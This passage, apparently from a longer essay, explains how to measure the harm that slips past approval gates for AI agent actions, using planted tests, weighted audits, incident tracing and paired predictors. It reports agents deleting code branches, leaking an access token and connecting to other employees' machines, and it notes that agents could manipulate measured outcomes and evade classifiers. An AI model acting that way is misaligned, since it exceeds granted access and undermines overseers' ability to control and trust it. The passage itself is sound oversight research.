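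The researchers suggest checking whether combining the labels changes how often the model selects members of each group. In the simulation with total bias, the gap between women's and men's selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 in the other biased simulations. A large shift is only a warning, because it can also mean the experts are correcting a biased outcome.

On 46,544 real hotline calls, the model trained on removals gave low priority to many cases in which a social worker later confirmed the allegations or offered the family help. The model trained on call workers' decisions found more of these cases but was much worse at predicting removals. The combined model did better on these cases than the model trained on removals alone and predicted removals about as well. The comparison covers only calls that workers had sent for investigation, so it can't show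 how any of the models would have performed on the rest.

Replacing recorded outcomes with reviewers' decisions wherever reviewers agree would be a bad idea for a gate on AI agents. Reviewers agree most about routine-looking actions, including harmful ones, so the method would treat their worst errors as expert knowledge. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also allow a one-sided version that uses agreement only on approvals or only on rejections. A developer could trust reviewers' consistent rejections, for which no outcomes exist, and use the recorded outcomes of the actions they approved. Nobody seems to have tested this on agents, and it would still depend on someone noticing the damage that approved actions cause.

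### Choosing a target

Approval is the better target for questions of permission and taste. It can also be the better target for questions of harm, if reviewers' mistakes are mostly random and good outcome data would take years to collect. If an agent could manipulate the measured outcome over several steps, it may be safer to train it on an overseer's forecast of each step than on the final result.

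Predicting consequences is better than predicting approval when reviewers share a blind spot and someone can observe the result without relying on them. The measurement must also cover what people care about, be outside the agent's control, and include some of the actions that reviewers would have blocked. A test run in an isolated copy comes close to meeting all these conditions for lost files, but hardly any of them hold for damage to a company's reputation.

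Many decisions need both predictions, and keeping them separate is safer than combining them into one score. For office_tmp, the predicted chance of approval was 98% and the chance that the deletion was harmless was 95%. Their average is 96.5%, so a gate that requires 95% would allow the deletion. A gate with a separate 2% limit on the chance of harm would block it, because that chance is 5%. The system could then list the folder's contents and ask the owner again. The owner would still decide, but without the false belief that the files were temporary.

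## How can the gap be measured in a working system?

A company that uses a gate to approve or block AI agents' actions can read the approval rate from its logs, but the logs don't show how many of the approved actions caused harm. Estimating that number can take anything from an afternoon of planted tests to months of collecting outcomes.

### Planted tests

In a planted test, a team inserts an action it knows to be dangerous into the review stream and records whether the reviewer stops it. The request can be fake, so that nothing happens if the reviewer approves it. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, 143 of 1,053 people blocked the planted command. That is a catch rate c of 13.6%, with a 95% margin of error of

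1.96 · √(c(1 − c)/n) = 1.96 · √(0.136 · 0.864/1,053) ≈ 2.1 percentage points.

With only 100 testers, the margin of error would have been about 7 points, still small enough to tell a catch rate of 14% from one of 50%.

A team can estimate how many dangerous actions get through from the reviewers' catch rate and the number of dangerous actions they rejected. The catch rate alone isn't enough, because it doesn't depend on how many dangerous actions there are. Suppose users with a 13.6% catch rate rejected 14 commands last month that really were dangerous. Then about 14/0.136 = 103 dangerous commands reached them, and they approved the other 89.

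This estimate assumes that real dangers are as easy to catch as planted ones. Anthropic's March tests of auto mode give some reason to doubt that. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Part of the difference may be because the synthetic cases were all leaks. Planted cases can also be harder to catch than real ones. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% miss rate on Apollo Research's attacks as the rate in real traffic, because Apollo designed those attacks to find weaknesses.

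An overall catch rate can hide a kind of danger that reviewers miss. If a team plants 20 examples of each of five kinds of danger, and reviewers catch every example of four kinds and none of the fifth, the overall catch rate is 80%. Separate catch rates for each kind are more useful, though the team can only plant kinds of danger that somebody has thought of.

### What searches for rare targets show

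Airport screeners and radiologists also look for dangers that rarely appear, and psychologists have studied how rarity affects such searches. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes similar increases across many tasks, from about 10% to 30% or 40%. When targets are rare, people's ability to tell them from other objects mostly stays the same, but they require more evidence before reporting one. Professionals show the same pattern as novices.

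A test that plants dangerous commands can change how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers see a dangerous command in every tenth request, they will probably catch a larger share than they would in ordinary work.

Airports in many countries use this method routinely. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, and notifies the screener as soon as they spot the planted threat. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training.

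Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also make people better at finding real ones. Participants looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary trials. In one block, the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a target, and showed participants where it was after they answered. When all 50 contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter in the ordinary trials, but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that this happened because people looked first at shapes resembling the target the researchers had planted most often.

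The participants were students searching for letters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people reading commands. But a team that plants only file deletions shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at noticing leaked passwords. The plants also doubled the share of trials with a target, from 20% to 40%, and Becker and colleagues conclude that the plants helped by making targets seem more common. A team therefore has to plant often to raise vigilance, but should plant rarely if it wants to measure ordinary vigilance.

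A second reader may work as well as inserted test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 study, found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen for cancer.

### Auditing approved actions

A team can find dangers that nobody thought to plant by giving a sample of approved actions to people with more time, better information or more expertise than the original reviewers.

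The sample has to include actions that the gate approved confidently. In the earlier example of 2,100 actions, 60 of the 64 harmful ones that got through were among the 2,000 that looked routine, so an audit of the uncertain cases could find at most the other 4. A random sample of 200 routine-looking actions would contain about six harmful ones, and the chance that it would contain none is well below 1%.

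Real harm rates are usually much lower than 3%, so an audit may find nothing. If a share h of approved actions is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all harmless is

(1 − h)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nh).

If a fraction h of approved actions is harmful, the chance that n random audits find no harm is about e^(−nh), which falls to 5% when nh = ln 20, or about 3. After n clean audits, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is therefore about 3/n. A bound of 1% takes 300 clean audits, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000, or 250 hours at five minutes each. If one of the 3,000 is harmful, the bound rises to about 0.16%. Even a bound of 0.1% allows for up to 1,000 harmful actions a month if the gate approves a million.

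Such a bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports no false positives in 10,000 trials and calculates an upper bound of 0.0384% on the false positive rate, using a slightly more cautious formula than 3/n. But the trials came from templates, and the paper notes that they can't show how the gates handle hostile content the gates weren't tuned for.

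Repeated trials can also make a sample look larger than it is. Anthropic commissioned a test in which the company Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents in 72 scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on each model's hijack rate would be 0.4%. If the ten attempts in a scenario tend to turn out the same way, the effective sample size is closer to 72, and the bound is about 4%.

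### Sampling where harm is likelier

A team can save work by auditing risky-looking actions more heavily, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a gate approved 100,000 actions last month, and a cheap risk score picks out 5,000 that touch passwords, shared storage or live databases. The team audits 500 from each group (the numbers are invented):

| | Higher risk score | Lower risk score |
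|---|---|---|
| Approved actions | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Harmful actions among them (unknown to the team) | 100 | 19 |
| Audited | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful actions found | 10 | 0 |
| Approved actions that each audited one represents | 10 | 190 |

A simple random sample of 1,000 would find only about one harmful action, and 30% of the time it would find none. This audit finds ten. They make up 1% of the sample, but that isn't the harm rate, because the team deliberately looked where harm was likelier. Each audited action has to count as many times as the number of actions it represents:

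estimated harm rate = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where N is the number of approved actions, yᵢ is 1 if audited action i was harmful and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the chance that the team would select it. Here the sum is 10 × 10 + 0 × 190 = 100, so the estimate is 100 in 100,000, or 0.10%. The true rate is 0.12%. With these numbers, the method is about as precise as a random sample of 2,600.

The saving depends on the risk score. If the score misses the same harms as the reviewers, most of the harm will be in the second group, where the audit is weak. Finding no harm in 500 actions from that group is still consistent with a harm rate of up to 0.6%, or 570 harmful actions. Finding one harmful action there would raise the estimated total from 100 to 290. Every approved action therefore needs some chance of being audited, however low its risk score.

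*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest has measured harmful content this way every day for over a year. The system selects posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, with a minimum so that every post has some chance of being selected. A language model then labels the sample, and people check some of its labels. In three policy areas, using the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

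Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise, because a few low-risk posts then get very large weights. In a simulation, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but using its fourth power gave an interval 2.9 times wider than using the score itself. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score less accurate, the estimates became less precise but stayed correct on average.

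OpenAI's LASER method also uses simple classifiers, together with reasoning models, to select data for safety evaluation. A targeted search can find harmful cases without weighting them, but the team can estimate a harm rate only if it knows each case's chance of selection.

### When the auditor is wrong

Auditors make mistakes too, and when harm is rare, false alarms distort the result most. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.1%, and auditors recognize 90% of harmful actions but mistakenly label one in a thousand harmless actions harmful. The measured rate is then 0.19%, nearly double the true one, and about half of the actions labeled harmful are actually harmless. A team that knows the auditors' error rates can correct for them with the earlier formula for reviewers' verdicts, but the formula again can't correct for a kind of harm that auditors nearly always miss.

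The auditor's errors must differ from the reviewer's, because the harmful actions in a sample of approvals are the ones the reviewer missed. Rao and Callison-Burch found that other judges repeated 96% of a decision model's most confident errors. If auditors missed 96% of the 60 harmful actions in the routine-looking group, a complete audit of all 2,000 would find two or three. The team would then estimate the harm rate at about 0.1% instead of 3%, and a larger sample would only make them more confident in the wrong estimate.

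Useful auditors might have the results of a trial run, know how the backups work, or check a month later whether anyone tried to restore the deleted files. The team can plant known harmful actions in the audit to estimate how much harm its auditors catch.

Auditors may also disagree about what counts as harm, and a high agreement rate can hide this. In Lee and colleagues' audit of Jev's verdicts, the two annotators agreed on about 85% of the responses that both labeled, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.21. This is because people who label nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time by chance. A team in this position can report two harm rates, one counting actions that either auditor called harmful and one counting only those that both did.

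A sudden rise in measured harm may come from changes in how auditors label posts rather than from changes in the system. When Pinterest sees such a rise, its team relabels the same sample and sends the posts that most influence the estimate to experts. Dobi and colleagues note that a larger sample doesn't help when label quality is the main problem.

Even when all the experts agree, they are still judging what the actions caused. Finding out what actually happened takes trial runs or follow-up, which may be practical only for a small random sample of the audited actions. Following up 100 of 3,000 audited actions can't confirm that the harm rate is very low, but it can show whether the experts are often wrong.

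### Tracing incidents back to approvals

A team can also trace past harm back to the decision that allowed it. This requires a record of the information given to the reviewer or gate, the predicted probabilities, the threshold, the verdict and the model version. The team also needs to know what the action changed, because the command that does the damage may not be the one the user thought they were approving, as seems to have happened with Davidov's family photos.

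Tracing incidents shows which part of the system failed. Suppose a company investigates 12 incidents and finds that seven actions never reached the gate because a rule let them through, the gate approved four with high confidence, and a person approved one after it was escalated. Improving the gate's classifier would address at most four of the 12.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents, such as an agent deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction, or uploading an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster. Old incidents can also serve as tests. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal cases in which a model had pursued misaligned actions. The new system caught considerably more of the actions, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be of low severity. Someone else might rate one of the missed cases as more serious, because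 the model had connected to other running machines without a good reason, and had tried and failed to connect to some that belonged to other employees.

If a gate now stops every known incident, its developers may just have tuned it to those incidents, so a fair test needs incidents they haven't seen. Anthropic had Apollo Research test its improved classifier on a separate set of attacks. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

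Incident records can't give a harm rate, because they include only harm that somebody noticed, reported and connected to an action. Dobi and colleagues found that the measured amount of harmful content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Some people seek out harmful posts and so don't report them. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean that a system has become safer or that its failures have become harder to notice.

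### Comparing two scores

The most demanding method is to run an approval predictor and a harm predictor side by side and investigate where they disagree. The harm predictor has to learn from something other than the reviewers' verdicts, such as trial runs or recorded outcomes, or it will repeat their mistakes. Suppose the two predictors score 10,000 actions (again with invented numbers):

| | Predicted harm below 2% | Predicted harm 2% or more |
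|---|---|---|
| **Predicted approval 95% or more** | 9,000 | 150 |
| **Predicted approval below 95%** | 700 | 150 |

The 150 actions in the top right are the most likely to be confident misses, since reviewers would probably approve them but the harm predictor rates them as dangerous. If the team tests all 150 in isolated copies, it might find that 12 do damage. The 700 in the bottom left may be needless blocks, or safe actions that the user hasn't permitted.

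Paired tests can check whether a system separates permission from harm. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) presents the same operation in four contexts that differ in what the user has authorized, with 40 scenarios and 160 inputs in the main test. A model that responds only to how dangerous an operation looks would give the same answer in all four contexts. In a pair with one permitted and one forbidden action, it would get one answer right but never both, so scoring whole pairs exposes the problem. The tests of Caper instead kept the request and command the same and changed what the command would do.

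The authorization tests also count invalid answers in the total. One guard model, PolicyGuard, gave invalid answers to 67 of the 160 inputs. Leaving these out would have hidden a serious fault, because a working gate has to do something even when its classifier gives no usable answer.

Reviewing disagreements can't reveal a danger that both predictors miss, so the team would still have to audit some of the 9,000 actions that both rate as safe. If it checked 300 of these at random and found no harm, the 9,000 could still include up to 90 harmful actions, far more than the 12 it found by reviewing the disagreements.
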